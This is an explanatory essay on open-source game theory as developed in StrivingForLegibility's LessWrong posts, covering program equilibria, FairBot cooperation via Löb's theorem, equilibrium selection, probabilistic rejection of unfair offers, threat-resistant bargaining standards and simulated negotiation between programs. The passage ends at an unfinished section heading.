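# StrivingForLegibility on bargaining, equilibrium selection and commitment among open-source agents

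## If programs can read each other's code and cooperate, what is left to settle?

Open-source game theory studies *open-source games*, in which players have computer programs choose for them and each program can read the others' source code before it acts. A program can therefore try to work out what its opponents will do and base its own move on the answer, whereas an ordinary player can only guess. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the field's central concept, the *program equilibrium*, which is a set of programs, one for each player, such that no player gains by submitting a different program while the others keep theirs. It extends the Nash equilibrium, in which no player gains by changing only its own action, from actions to programs.

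StrivingForLegibility, a pseudonymous author on the discussion forum LessWrong, wrote a run of posts on the subject in the winter of 2023–24. *A Decision Theory Can Be Rational or Computable, but Not Both* appeared on 21 December 2023. Three posts on how software can form reliable beliefs about a strategic situation followed on 28 December: *An Ontology for Strategic Epistemology*, *Building Trust in Strategic Settings* and *Distributed Strategic Epistemology*. The posts on games, most of which are collected on LessWrong's topic page *Open Source Game Theory* (2023), began with *Social Choice Theory and Logical Handshakes* on 29 December. The rest appeared in January 2024: *Best-Responding Is Not Always the Best Response* and *Using Threats to Achieve Socially Optimal Outcomes* (both on the 4th), *In Strategic Time, Open-Source Games Are Loopy* (the 18th), *Logical Line-Of-Sight Makes Games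 Sequential or Loopy* and *Legibility Makes Logical Line-Of-Sight Transitive* (both on the 19th), *Reframing Acausal Trolling as Acausal Patronage* (the 23rd, according to the LessWrong archive), *Incorporating Mechanism Design Into Decision Theory* and *To Boldly Code* (both on the 26th), and *Counterfactual Mechanism Networks* (the 30th).

### Cooperation by proof

The usual test case is the Prisoner's Dilemma, which StrivingForLegibility presents in a version by Nicky Case. Alice and Bob each stand in front of a machine. If Alice puts $100 into hers, $200 comes out of Bob's, and vice versa. Putting the money in counts as cooperating, and keeping it counts as defecting. If both cooperate, each gains $100, and if both defect, neither gains anything. If only one defects, the defector gains $200 and the cooperator loses $100. Whatever Bob does, Alice is $100 better off if she keeps her money.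 The same is true for Bob, so if both reason this way, they both defect and gain nothing.

Tennenholtz's solution was a program that cooperates if the other program's source code is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. Two copies cooperate, and neither player gains by submitting something else. But a single extra space in one of the programs makes both defect. Looser tests of the text can accept programs that won't cooperate. Filan (2026), in *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, recalls a tournament in which many entrants cooperated with any program that contained a certain string, which taken alone would mean "I will cooperate with you". A program can contain such a string and never act on it. Filan grants that the rule does not quite make sense, but thinks such crude checks can still be better than nothing when a program has little computing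 power to analyze its opponent.

Simulation looks more promising than matching text, except that two programs simulating each other never finish, because each simulation starts another. Bárász, Christiano, Fallenstein and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, replaced simulation with proof. Their program FairBot searches for a proof of the statement "my counterpart outputs Cooperate". It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

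Two FairBots cooperate rather than stalling in the same way, each waiting for the other. This follows from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955: if a formal system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", then it can prove S itself. Let S be "both FairBots cooperate", and suppose S had a proof. Each FairBot would then find a proof that the other cooperates and so cooperate itself, making S true. The formal system can prove this implication because it concerns only what a known piece of code does. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove S without assuming that a proof exists. Both FairBots' searches find the proof, so both cooperate.

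The pair is also a program equilibrium. If Bob switches to a program that defects against Alice's FairBot, no valid proof of its cooperation exists, so her FairBot defects too and Bob gets nothing. If he switches to one that cooperates, he gets at most the $100 he was already getting. Mutual cooperation is not a Nash equilibrium of the underlying game, where either player could gain an extra $100 by defecting, but access to source code makes it stable.

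### Too many stable outcomes

Unfortunately, the same access also makes many other outcomes stable. Tennenholtz proved that program equilibria can sustain exactly those payoffs that are feasible and individually rational. Payoffs are *feasible* if some way of playing the game produces them, and *individually rational* if each player gets at least the amount it could secure if the other did its worst. To sustain any outcome that meets both requirements, each player submits a program that plays its part in that outcome if the other program is the expected one, and otherwise plays whatever hurts the other player most. Neither player then gains by switching programs.

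In the game with the machines, the worst Bob can do to Alice is defect, and she can then still get zero by defecting too. Any feasible deal that gives both players at least zero can therefore be stable. In one such deal, Alice always pays in and Bob's program pays in 60% of the time. Alice expects 0.6 × $100 − 0.4 × $100 = $20, and Bob expects 0.6 × $100 + 0.4 × $200 = $140. This lopsided deal is stable because Alice would drop from $20 to zero if she submitted a program that refused it. The even split of $100 each, the reverse deal in which Alice expects $140 and Bob $20, and mutual defection are also stable.

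This is the problem of *equilibrium selection*, in which players have to settle on one of several equilibria that they rank differently. All the equilibria are stable, so stability can't decide between them. If Alice's program accepts only the even split and Bob's accepts only the split that gives him $140, neither program matches the one the other requires, so both defect and both players get nothing. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (Center on Long-Term Risk, April 2026) raises the same concern about powerful AI systems. Conditional commitments could let such systems cooperate where they otherwise would not, but the ability to commit could also let several parties lock in incompatible demands. Each side may then want to commit first, which starts a commitment race.

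### Chicken, with and without a coin

A reader asked how the game of Chicken fits into decision theory, and StrivingForLegibility answered with a small example. Two drivers head towards each other, and each either goes Straight or Swerves. Alice's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Bob goes Straight | Bob Swerves |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice goes Straight** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |
| **Alice Swerves** | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |

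In textbook Chicken, two drivers who both swerve do fairly well. Here they get as little as two who crash, so both players badly want to end up on different actions, but they disagree about who gets the payoff of 2.

Suppose first that the programs cannot read each other and each randomises independently. In such an equilibrium, each player must expect the same payoff from both actions, or it would stop randomising. If Bob goes Straight with probability *p*, Alice expects 2(1 − *p*) from going Straight and *p* from Swerving. These are equal when *p* = 2/3, so each driver goes Straight with probability 2/3 and expects a payoff of 2/3.

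The author's comment swaps these probabilities, giving Straight 1/3. That is not an equilibrium, because against a driver who Swerves two times in three, going Straight pays 4/3 and Swerving pays only 1/3. The comment's payoff of 2/3 is still correct, because with either set of probabilities the drivers choose different actions in four plays out of nine and average 1.5 each when they do. With the swapped probabilities, a driver also expects exactly 2/3 whatever the other driver does, so 2/3 is the amount each player can secure alone.

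Alice and Bob waste five plays in nine by choosing the same action, and a shared coin flip would prevent this. On heads, Alice goes Straight and Bob Swerves; on tails, they trade places. Each then has an expected payoff of 1.5. StrivingForLegibility compares the coin to a traffic light. Any signal works if both programs can observe it and neither can predict it, and programs that can exchange messages can generate one themselves. To keep either side from steering the result, each picks a random bit and sends the other a cryptographically sealed copy. Once both copies have arrived, they open them, and Alice goes Straight if the bits match.

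The light needs no enforcement. If it signals Swerve to Alice, she knows that Bob is about to go Straight, so she gets 1 by obeying and 0 by disobeying. Game theorists call this a correlated equilibrium. A signal to cooperate doesn't work in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because it doesn't make Bob's move depend on whether Alice obeys. Bob will pay in whatever she does, so she gets $200 by disobeying and $100 by obeying.

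In a *logical handshake*, each program carries out its part of a plan because it has verified that the others will carry out theirs. If Alice submits a program that would defect, Bob's program fails to verify its cooperation and defects as well, so she now chooses between $100 and nothing. The handshake changes the consequences of deviating without changing the payoffs in the table, which is why StrivingForLegibility thinks handshakes can reach outcomes better than any correlated equilibrium.

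Programs can also combine the two devices, using the coin to choose an outcome and the handshake to enforce it. The author takes this idea from an earlier LessWrong writer, cousin_it, who noted that it still leaves "the problem of fairness". In Chicken, for example, the *Pareto frontier*, the set of outcomes in which nobody can do better without someone else doing worse, is a straight line from 1 for Alice and 2 for Bob to 2 for Alice and 1 for Bob. A suitably weighted coin can reach any point on the line, and a handshake can enforce any of them because each gives both players at least 1, more than the 2/3 that each can secure alone. Although the fair coin gives the midpoint and looks like the obvious choice, a program's author may prefer a coin that favours Alice nine times in ten, and a handshake can enforce that just as well.

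### Choosing which prediction comes true

The author's general tool for handshakes is a *logical crystal ball*, a software module that reasons about other programs. It takes a program to analyse, the input that program will receive, and a list of permissible outputs ranked by desirability. It returns a proof that the program will produce one of these outputs, the most desirable that logic and computing power allow it to prove, or an error message explaining why it found no proof. For continuous choices, such as sums of money, two functions can replace the list, one expressing preferences and the other marking which outputs are permissible.

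A device for prediction needs to be given the outcome its user prefers, as RaifBot shows. RaifBot is the reverse of FairBot. It defects if it can prove that its counterpart will defect, and otherwise cooperates. A designer might choose it to give strangers the benefit of the doubt, yet two RaifBots defect against each other. Löb's argument applies again, with S as "both RaifBots defect". If S had a proof, each would find it and defect, which would make S true; hence S has a proof, and both defect. For two FairBots or two RaifBots, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both consistent predictions, in the sense that either would come true if the programs could prove it and acted on it. Each pair ends up with the outcome it tries to prove, which is cooperation for FairBots and defection for RaifBots.

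RaifBot does even worse against FairBot, at least in the idealised setting where proof searches have no time limit. FairBot would have to prove that its own defection is unprovable in order to prove that RaifBot cooperates. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove that anything is unprovable, so FairBot finds no proof that RaifBot cooperates and defects. RaifBot cannot prove that FairBot will defect, for much the same reason, so it cooperates and loses its $100.

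The agents in *Robust Cooperation* act only on what they can prove about one another, and a computer can calculate the outcome in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows at a manageable rate with the size of the programs. For ordinary software, StrivingForLegibility points to Mayhem, which won a 2016 contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA. Mayhem traces possible paths through a compiled program to find security holes. It is good evidence that software can reason about other software, but it needs only one bad path to find a hole, whereas a handshake needs a proof of what the other program will finally do, and that program may itself be a complicated reasoner.

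Programs that can predict each other perfectly still face the problem of selecting an outcome. Suppose that Alice and Bob submit the same program for Chicken. It first looks for a proof that its counterpart Swerves, and goes Straight if it finds one. Otherwise, it looks for a proof that its counterpart goes Straight, and Swerves whether or not it finds one. Two copies of a deterministic program in mirror-image positions must choose the same action, so they get 0 each, even though each can read the other's code. Suppose instead that both programs put "Alice goes Straight, Bob Swerves" at the top of their lists. The argument that worked for two FairBots works again, and Alice gets 2 and Bob gets 1. If both put the fair coin at the top, each expects 1.5. A program's ranked list determines which self-fulfilling prediction it looks for, but selects an outcome only if the other program's list is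 compatible with it.

### When a direct handshake works

Programs can make their lists compatible by deriving them from the same rule. StrivingForLegibility uses *social choice theory* to get a rule that scores each *joint policy*, a full specification of what every player does in every situation, by how good it is for everyone together. If two programs can verify that they use the same rule, each finds the top-scoring joint policy and checks that the other will do its part. If the check fails, each falls back on something safer, such as its part of the best available Nash equilibrium. The method can work even when only some players share a rule. In a game of three players with two policies each, two who share a rule can act as a single player with four joint policies, whatever the third does.

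The author gives four conditions under which programs can simply shake hands on the best outcome:

- All of them can model each other accurately.
- They all share the same social choice theory.
- Finding the socially optimal joint policy is tractable for all of them.
- They all prefer that optimum to their baseline, which is what each gets if there is no agreement. (The author calls it the BATNA, for "best alternative to a negotiated agreement".)

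Sharing a social choice theory is a stricter requirement than it sounds. If both programs in Chicken score an outcome by adding up the two payoffs, every point on the frontier scores 3, and the rule selects nothing. StrivingForLegibility allows for ties by requiring the programs to share a tie-breaking rule too, but in Chicken that rule would make the whole choice. The tie also depends on the units used to measure how much each player likes things. If Bob's units change so that all his payoffs double, the sum is highest when he always goes Straight. Multiplying each player's gain over 2/3 instead picks the fair coin under either choice of units. Adding and multiplying are both respectable ways to score the common good, and two well-meaning designers could easily choose differently.

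The optimum can be hard to find because the number of joint policies grows so quickly. A player who observes five yes-or-no facts before choosing between two actions faces 32 possible situations and has 2³², or about four billion, policies. Two such players have about 18 quintillion joint policies. Some games have a structure that makes the search easy, but the author concedes that even evaluating one joint policy is hard in general.

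Choosing a baseline can reintroduce the selection problem. StrivingForLegibility suggests starting from whatever the programs would do if they could not read each other's code, and for Chicken takes this to be independent mixing, worth 2/3 to each player. But Chicken has two other equilibria under the same condition, one in which Alice always goes Straight and Bob always Swerves, and one with the roles reversed. If Alice's designer takes the first as the baseline, her program starts from a payoff of 2, and the only point on the frontier that gives her as much is the one where she always wins. StrivingForLegibility admits that the baseline is not always obvious.

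The author's later proposals rely on only one of the four conditions, accurate models. Programs that disagree about the optimum or cannot find it can still reject unfair offers some of the time, or negotiate inside simulations of each other.

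## How should a program answer an unfair offer?

Suppose Alice and Bob can share $100 if they agree on a split, and otherwise get nothing. Alice's program makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer of $99.99 for her and one cent for Bob. StrivingForLegibility asks what Bob's program should do. Economists call this the Ultimatum Game. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist who founded LessWrong, gives an everyday equivalent in *Ultimatum Game* (2016). The only used car for sale in a town is worth $5,000 to its owner and $8,000 to the only buyer. A buyer who credibly refuses to pay more than $5,300 is offering the owner a tenth of the $3,000 that the trade would create.

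In the classical analysis, Bob takes the cent because rejecting it would leave him with nothing. Alice can foresee this, so she has no reason to offer more. Bob could announce beforehand that he will reject anything below $50. But he would lose money by keeping his word, so game theorists call the announcement a *non-credible threat*, and a classically rational Alice ignores it.

If Alice can read Bob's program before she makes her offer, she doesn't have to guess whether he will keep his word. How his program answers low offers then affects what she offers him. StrivingForLegibility therefore judges a program by its whole policy, including responses that are never used because they deter the offers that would trigger them.

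### Accepting just often enough

A program that accepts every offer invites offers of one cent. One that rejects every offer below $50 gives Alice no reason to make such an offer, but if she sincerely believes that her fair share is $50.01, a one-cent disagreement costs the two of them $100. StrivingForLegibility adopts Yudkowsky's compromise, *probabilistic rejection*, in which Bob accepts an unfair offer only with a probability low enough that Alice would have done better by offering a fair split.

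Let *F* be the amount Bob considers Alice's fair share, and let *K* be the larger amount she proposes to keep. If Bob accepts with probability *p*, Alice expects *pK*, which is less than *F* whenever *p* is less than *F*/*K*. Bob therefore accepts with probability just under *F*/*K*. When *F* is $50, the limiting values are as follows.

| Alice would keep | Bob accepts just under | Alice expects | Bob expects | Lost on average |
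|---|---|---|---|---|
| $60 | 83.3% | $50 | $33.33 | $16.67 |
| $70 | 71.4% | $50 | $21.43 | $28.57 |
| $90 | 55.6% | $50 | $5.56 | $44.44 |
| $99.99 | 50.0% | $50 | half a cent | $50 |

Bob accepts even the one-cent offer about half the time. He gets almost nothing from it, but on average Alice gets no more than she would have from an even split.

*F* and *K* are gains over having no deal, not prices. If the car's owner thinks each side should gain $1,500, a buyer who offers $5,300 is trying to gain $2,700, and the owner should accept with a probability just under 1,500/2,700, or about 56%.

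A rejection also has to be final. Suppose that Alice can repeat a 60–40 offer once after a rejection, and that Bob's program draws a new random number each time. She then gets her $60 with probability 35/36, for an expected $58.33, which is more than she would get from a fair offer. Yudkowsky similarly warned, when he first wrote about such bargains, that a worse deal does not deter someone who can go next door and get the same offer again.

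### From a whiteboard to a novel

That first version, in Yudkowsky's *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013), involved no random rejection. Two programs play four rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each gets 12 points if both always cooperate and 8 if both always defect. One program offers to cooperate in three rounds if the other cooperates in all four, which would give the first program 14 points and the second 9. Yudkowsky would refuse this offer, even though 9 points is more than the 8 from mutual defection, because anyone who could read the code of a program that accepted would offer it the same terms.

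The problem is harder when the two sides sincerely disagree about what is fair. Suppose the other side thinks it fair to get 13 points and leave its partner 11. Yudkowsky would reject that too, but would accept 11 for the other side and 10 for its partner, because the other side then gets less than the 12 it could have had from an even split. His principle is to accept an unfair bargain only if the other side also does worse than it would under a fair one.

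In the comments, Stuart Armstrong proposed giving each player whatever the other player thinks it deserves. If Alice and Bob each claim $60 of the $100, each gets $40 and they waste only $20. However, Alice can then cut Bob's share without changing her own payoff. Another commenter imagined "pirates", who choose whatever is worst for the other player when their own payoff is the same either way. Even a small penalty gives a pirate a reason to be fair, which is why Bob accepts with a probability just under *F*/*K*.

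*Cooperative Oracles* (2017) turned the principle into a formal procedure. Each player specifies the outcomes in which it does not consider itself exploited. The players then choose an outcome in the overlap that they cannot jointly improve on without leaving the overlap. One of the paper's examples has the same payoffs, up to scale, as the game with the two machines. Each player thinks it should pay in 90% of the time while the other always pays in, which would give it $110 and the other $80. Each also insists that for every dollar it falls short of $110, the other must fall ten cents short of $80. The best outcome that satisfies both gives them about $76.67 each. Armstrong's rule would have given them $80 each, so the deterrent costs each player about $3.33.

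Yudkowsky added the randomness in a 2016 page: a responder might accept $4 out of $10 with probability 83%, leaving the proposer with an expected $4.98. He later put the rule into his online novel *Project Lawful*, where children in the fictional civilisation of dath ilan learn it by dividing twelve sweets. They also learn that a rejection is not retaliation, since an unfair offer may be an honest mistake. Kennedy's *Probabilistic Negotiation* quotes the passage, adapted to a $10 game. StrivingForLegibility cites the novel's version, in which negotiators first discuss what would be fair and may change their minds before anyone makes a final offer.

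People in laboratory experiments are much harsher. Yudkowsky reports that responders in a $10 game accepted 96% of $5 offers, 79% of $4 offers, 45% of $3 offers and 20% of $1 offers. A proposer who offered $3 could expect to earn $3.15, against $4.80 for an even split. Yudkowsky suggests that this severity may make sense because proposers can't tell whom they are facing. If responders accepted $3 with probability 70%, a proposer would expect $4.90, slightly less than the $5 from an even split that was always accepted. But if more than one responder in 14 were a pushover who accepted $3 nine times in ten, offering $3 would earn more than $5 on average. Bob's program doesn't need this extra severity against an opponent who can read it.

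Kennedy tried the method at work, telling a manager that Kennedy's chance of staying at the company would be 100% after the best possible performance rating, 90% after an average one and 50% after being put on an improvement plan. The rating was average, and Kennedy rolled a ten-sided die and stayed. The manager did not see the roll and declined an offer to make it cryptographically verifiable. Verification matters more between programs, because a program that can read its opponent's rule for random rejection still has to rely on the source of the random numbers.

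### When each side wants $60

One LessWrong reader told StrivingForLegibility that the randomness was unnecessary, since a firm commitment to reject unfair offers would deter them just as well. StrivingForLegibility replied with a case in which deterrence has already failed. Alice and Bob each think $60 of the $100 is their fair share, and Alice offers Bob $40. He thinks she deserves $40, so he accepts with a probability just under 40/60, or two-thirds. Alice expects about $40 and Bob about $26.67, so they lose about a third of the money on average, instead of all of it if Bob were certain to reject.

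Bob bears nearly all of this loss. Alice could have secured $40 by giving him the $60 he wanted, so holding out for her own figure costs her almost nothing, while it costs him $33.33. Armstrong's outcome of $40 each would be much better for Bob and no worse for Alice. They could reach it by agreeing on an even split that goes through 80% of the time, if they trusted each other not to exploit the lack of a deterrent.

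The clash is not a program equilibrium either. If Alice's program offers $40 whatever Bob submits, Bob would do better with a program that always accepts and gets him the full $40. Probabilistic rejection helps him only if Alice, or people like her, choose their programs based on how his will respond. A commenter on *Probabilistic Negotiation* raised the same objection about a proposer who fixes an offer before hearing the responder's terms, which is how a commitment race begins.

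The rule doesn't restrain a greedy responder by itself. If Bob sets *F* at $10 and Alice makes the offer that pays her most, she offers him $90. Alice has to restrain him through her own policy. Yudkowsky would offer $9 at most 55% of the time to a program that rejects anything below $9 out of $10, so the program would get less than $5 on average. Neither side then has an incentive to exaggerate its claim if the other side's idea of fairness is already settled. Yudkowsky conceded that nobody had derived such an arrangement from more basic principles of rational choice.

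### Which threats are acceptable?

Bob's threat to reject an offer of one cent is non-credible in the classical sense, and so are many blackmailers' threats. StrivingForLegibility wants programs to make threats like Bob's and to resist blackmail. The model is again dath ilan, whose government imposes only penalties it would still want to impose after someone has broken the law, such as exiling a murderer.

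StrivingForLegibility proposes a general rule for two-player games. Under this rule, you choose a policy to which the other player's best response produces a socially optimal outcome, according to your own social choice theory. If the other player has already chosen a policy, you treat it as an offer. Your best response accepts the offer, but you should sometimes respond differently if accepting would reward a policy that is bad for the two of you together.

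Bob's policy in the table passes this test if his social choice theory favours an even split, because Alice's best response is to offer one. But if he threatens to publish her private letters unless she pays him $50, her best response may be to pay. A social choice theory that only adds up payoffs gives no reason to reject this blackmail, since the payment leaves the total unchanged. The blackmail fails the test only if the theory already takes account of who should get what.

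Two definitions of "threat" that avoid the word "fair" both count refusing an unfair offer as a threat. Under the first, a threat is an act that makes the person doing it worse off and is meant to hurt someone else, which describes Bob refusing Alice's offer of one cent. Under the second, a threat is an act that someone plans only because the other person will respond to the plan. Bob's refusal fits this too, since his only reason to refuse is to get better offers. LessWrong users were still debating in July 2026 whether rejecting unfair offers is a threat.

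A better test compares Alice's outcome with her baseline, which is what she would have had without Bob. Refusing the cent leaves her with nothing, the same as her baseline, while publishing her letters leaves her worse off. This distinguishes withholding cooperation from inflicting harm without deciding how to divide $100. But it also permits Bob to refuse everything below $99, since that refusal leaves Alice at her baseline too, so calling his demand excessive requires a standard of fairness.

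The baseline itself can be in dispute. In an example from StrivingForLegibility's 2024 posts, Bob has to pay Alice to stop polluting if she is free to pollute by default. Otherwise, she has to compensate him before she starts. Who is threatening whom depends on what each was entitled to before bargaining began.

If Alice alone decides how to divide the $100, the other player has nothing to threaten her with, and a selfish Alice keeps it all. StrivingForLegibility grants that only incentives from outside the game could change her mind, but still thinks it is wrong to build software that can recognise the right action and takes the selfish one instead. Because of cases like this, a participant in the discussion of *A Case for Fairness Enforcing Irrational Behavior* wondered whether fairness belongs in an agent's values and not just in its strategy, but worried that agents would then owe something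 to random aliens in everything they did.

Mikhail Samin extended probabilistic rejection to threats in September 2024. The target works out *F*, the threatener's payoff from a fair agreement, and gives in just rarely enough to keep the threatener's expected payoff below *F*. If the threatener gets *K* when the target gives in and loses *c* when the target refuses, the probability of giving in must stay below (*F* + *c*)/(*K* + *c*). When *c* is zero, this is the rule for the Ultimatum Game.

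In Samin's version of Chicken, a driver who goes straight gets 5 if the other swerves, and both lose 100 in a crash. Samin takes 2 as the fair payoff, so the target swerves at the limit of 102/105, or about 97% of the time. Since a driver who swerves loses 1, the target expects to lose about 4, far less than the 100 it would lose in a certain crash. When the threatener's payoffs are unknown, Samin advises refusing outright.

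### What is a fair share?

All of these calculations take *F* as given. StrivingForLegibility reports that Yudkowsky considers an equal split fair when the parties are dividing money. For bargaining in general, StrivingForLegibility's favourite standard is the *Kalai-Smorodinsky solution*, although the author is more confident in probabilistic rejection than in any definition of fairness. Each player's maximum is the most it could get without pushing the other below its baseline. The solution is the point on the Pareto frontier at which both players get the same fraction of the way from their baseline to their maximum.

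The best-known alternative to Kalai-Smorodinsky is the *Nash bargaining solution*, which maximises the product of the players' gains over the baseline. If Alice and Bob value every dollar equally, both solutions give them $50 each. Suppose instead that dollars beyond the first $50 are worth nothing to Alice. The Nash solution is still $50 each. Under Kalai-Smorodinsky, her maximum is $50 and Bob's is $100, so each gets two-thirds of their own maximum, or $33.33 for her and $66.67 for him.

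If Bob proposes the Kalai-Smorodinsky split to Alice, whose program uses the Nash solution, she accepts with a probability just under 50/66.67, or 75%. On average he gets about $50 and she gets about $25, so the difference between their standards loses them a quarter of the money, although neither was trying to exploit the other.

In the 2024 posts, StrivingForLegibility defends *geometric utilitarianism*, which gives each person a weight and maximises a weighted product of their payoffs instead of a weighted sum. Suppose Alice and Bob split $100, with Alice getting *x* dollars and having weight *w*, and Bob having weight 1 − *w*. The weighted sum is *wx* + (1 − *w*)(100 − *x*), a straight line in *x*. The sum is therefore highest when all the money goes to whoever has the larger weight, and if *w* is exactly one-half, every split gives the same sum.

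The weighted product is *x*^*w* × (100 − *x*)^(1 − *w*). Taking logarithms and setting the slope to zero gives *w*/*x* = (1 − *w*)/(100 − *x*), so *x* = 100*w*. A weight of 0.6 gives Alice $60, and equal weights give the Nash solution.

The same holds for lotteries over something indivisible, such as a hat. A weighted product can rank a coin toss above both of its possible outcomes, but a weighted sum never does. The economist John Harsanyi proved that a group must maximise a weighted sum if it obeys the standard axioms of rational choice and respects its members' unanimous preferences. StrivingForLegibility reads this as showing that such a group cannot represent a voluntary agreement, because in a case like the $100 no weights favour a compromise that both members would accept.

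Weighted products allow compromise, but they don't determine how much each person should get. StrivingForLegibility shows that suitable weights can justify any outcome on the Pareto frontier after the fact, and accepts that people must choose the weights and the permissible options on other grounds. If Alice's designer gives her a weight of 0.6 and Bob's designer gives him 0.6, their demands conflict again because each wants $60.

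### Standards that reward weapons

A standard of fairness can also reward the power to do harm. Diffractor, another pseudonymous LessWrong author, examines one such standard, the *CoCo value* (short for "cooperative-competitive"), in *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* (2022). Two players first imagine a fight in which each maximises its own payoff minus the other's. They then take the actions with the highest total payoff and split equally what they gain compared with the fight, with one paying the other if necessary.

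Suppose that Bob can either make $41 for himself and nothing for Alice, or make $61 for the two of them to share. His CoCo value is the $41 he would get in a fight plus half of the remaining $20, for a total of $51. If he then invents a way of hurting Alice that costs him nothing and that she would pay $1,000 to avoid, his CoCo value rises by $500 to $551, because he would use the invention in the imagined fight. Alice would owe him $490 of her own money, even though he never actually uses it.

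Diffractor's first remedy is to replace the fight with a correlated equilibrium, in which each player's fallback is a best response to the other's, so nobody chooses a fallback merely to frighten the other side. But a game can have many correlated equilibria, and the players still have to select one. In this example, hurting Alice also doesn't reduce Bob's payoff, so it is one of his best responses, and the harmful fallback remains an equilibrium unless it makes him at least slightly worse off. One commenter objected that an agent free to choose its whole policy might well choose the harsh fallback, and that ruling it out assumes the agent will reconsider once talks have failed.

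Diffractor's later proposal, the *ROSE value* (for "random-order surplus extraction"), averages over which player moves first. The first mover pays the other just enough to cooperate and keeps the rest of what it can extract with its move. The second mover then claims any further gain the two can make together. In the example, Bob gets $41 and Alice gets $20 whether or not Bob has the weapon.

Bob can still profit from a weapon that he uses only if Alice refuses his terms. His profit depends on what he would gain from her compliance, not on how badly he could hurt her. If the threat would make him $10 better off and her $100 worse off, she can buy him off for about $10. Diffractor therefore describes the ROSE value as resistant to threats, but not immune to them.

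## How can programs with different ideas of the best outcome still reach a deal?

Alice and Bob could avoid many rejected offers by talking before either makes a final one. If their programs can't exchange messages but can read each other's code, each can work out how a conversation between them would go and act on the result. StrivingForLegibility proposes this method near the end of *Delegative Decision Theory*, the author's sequence on what sorts of software people should trust with their decisions.

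### Commitments as sets of policies

Suppose that a program could follow any policy in a set Π. A *logical commitment* is the verifiable fact that it will follow a policy in some subset Φ. The program has committed to nothing if Φ is the whole of Π, and to a single policy if that is all Φ contains. Anyone who can analyse the program's code can see which policies it rules out, so it doesn't have to announce its commitment.

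A *conditional commitment* applies only if some condition holds. FairBot makes two, one for when its proof search succeeds and one for when it fails. A *joint commitment* is a subset of the joint policies. In Chicken, Alice and Bob might jointly commit to choosing different actions, which leaves two of the four combinations.

A joint commitment can't always be split into separate promises. In this example, each driver may still go Straight or Swerve, so they could crash if they chose independently. They need a further step, such as a coin flip, to settle on one of the two remaining combinations. Further steps are easy to add, because each new commitment only removes more joint policies.

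### Acting as if a negotiation had happened

StrivingForLegibility calls anything that reshapes incentives a *mechanism*. Auctions, markets and votes are examples. Programs that can simulate one another can use a mechanism that nobody has built. They can act as if they had held a vote by working out how everyone would have voted and then doing what the result requires. They can also combine mechanisms, acting as if everyone owned certain goods and then traded them in a market.

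*Incorporating Justice Theory into Decision Theory*, an earlier post in the sequence, applies the idea to people. Suppose you can gain $100,000 by doing something that costs someone else $20,000, and asking them first is impractical. In a negotiation, they might reasonably have wanted the $20,000 back and half of the remaining $80,000. So you go ahead and pay them $60,000, and each of you ends up $40,000 better off. This approach fails if the other person would have held out for nearly everything. In that case, StrivingForLegibility would pay what one's own standard of fairness requires, or what a generally accepted standard requires if that is more generous.

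A program can use an imagined auction to weigh outsiders' preferences about what it does. In *Reframing Acausal Trolling as Acausal Patronage*, TrollBot cooperates only with programs that would cooperate with DefectBot, which always defects. PrudentBot cooperates only with programs that would cooperate with it and defect against DefectBot. A program can't satisfy both, but it can treat their conditions as competing bids for its behaviour. StrivingForLegibility would ignore any bid for an unsafe or morally prohibited action.

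### A treaty without messages

In the story *To Boldly Code*, Alice and Bob belong to civilisations that cannot communicate. Each writes a program to play a game on their behalf. Before playing, Alice's program, AliceBot, simulates a negotiation in which copies of both programs discuss what to commit to. The author calls these copies *Negotiators* and the programs that will play the game *Implementers*.

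Implementer AliceBot gives both Negotiators the information they need, and the simulation lets them send each other messages. Negotiator AliceBot offers to discuss joint commitments and lists the conditions its Implementer will check before doing its part. Negotiator BobBot must then reply with conditions of its own or end the talks.

Bob, however, had designed a different negotiation, and BobBot simulates that one first. The copy of AliceBot in that simulation detects that Implementer AliceBot will ignore the result, so it stops with an error message instead of making promises that Implementer AliceBot won't keep. BobBot then falls back on a formal verification tool, which analyses AliceBot's code and finds the negotiation that AliceBot's behaviour depends on.

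The Negotiators have too many joint policies to search one by one, but Alice has found ways to rule out large groups of them. The real programs can't communicate, so they can't divide the remaining work. Each has to do all of it, which limits the search to what the weaker program can manage.

Each program scores joint policies by its designer's social choice theory. This tends to bring the programs closer together than if each pursued only its own payoff, but some disagreement remains. Negotiator BobBot replies that its Implementer will do its part of a joint commitment on three conditions:

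- Implementer AliceBot gave Negotiator BobBot all the material information.
- Implementer AliceBot will do its own part.
- The commitment passes Bob's test of fairness.

By Alice's standards, Bob's test slightly favours him and would allow her only $48 if they were sharing $100. Alice's protocol limits Bob's gain to what he allows her, so each can get at most $48, minus a two-cent penalty that gives them an incentive to agree on a standard. They each end up with $47.98, which together is about 96% of the total. The Implementers confirm that all the conditions are met and carry out the deal. Each designer then sees a message reporting a surplus of $959,608,188.31 at 96% efficiency. A full agreement would therefore have been worth about $1 billion, so the disagreement cost them about $40 million.

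Under Stuart Armstrong's rule, Bob would get $50 however little he allowed Alice, but under Alice's cap he loses a dollar for every dollar he denies her. Under probabilistic rejection, Alice would accept her $48 with a probability just under 50/52, or 96%. That wastes almost as much money as the cap does, but Bob would expect nearly $50 and Alice only about $46.15. The cap divides the loss evenly and gives Bob a stronger reason to be fair, since he would have earned $2.02 more by allowing Alice $50. BobBot can't act on that reason because it applies Bob's test without evaluating whether the test could be improved.

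One reader commented that they lost motivation after two paragraphs, skipped to the end and did not find it enlightening. The author explained that the story started as part of the previous post, and summarised it as an example of using simulated mechanisms to make logical commitments in an arbitrary game. The reader replied that putting this explanation at the top would remove the objection. Even with that explanation, nobody can check how the programs get from the game's payoffs to the deal, because the story never specifies the game.

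### Whose negotiation do they use?

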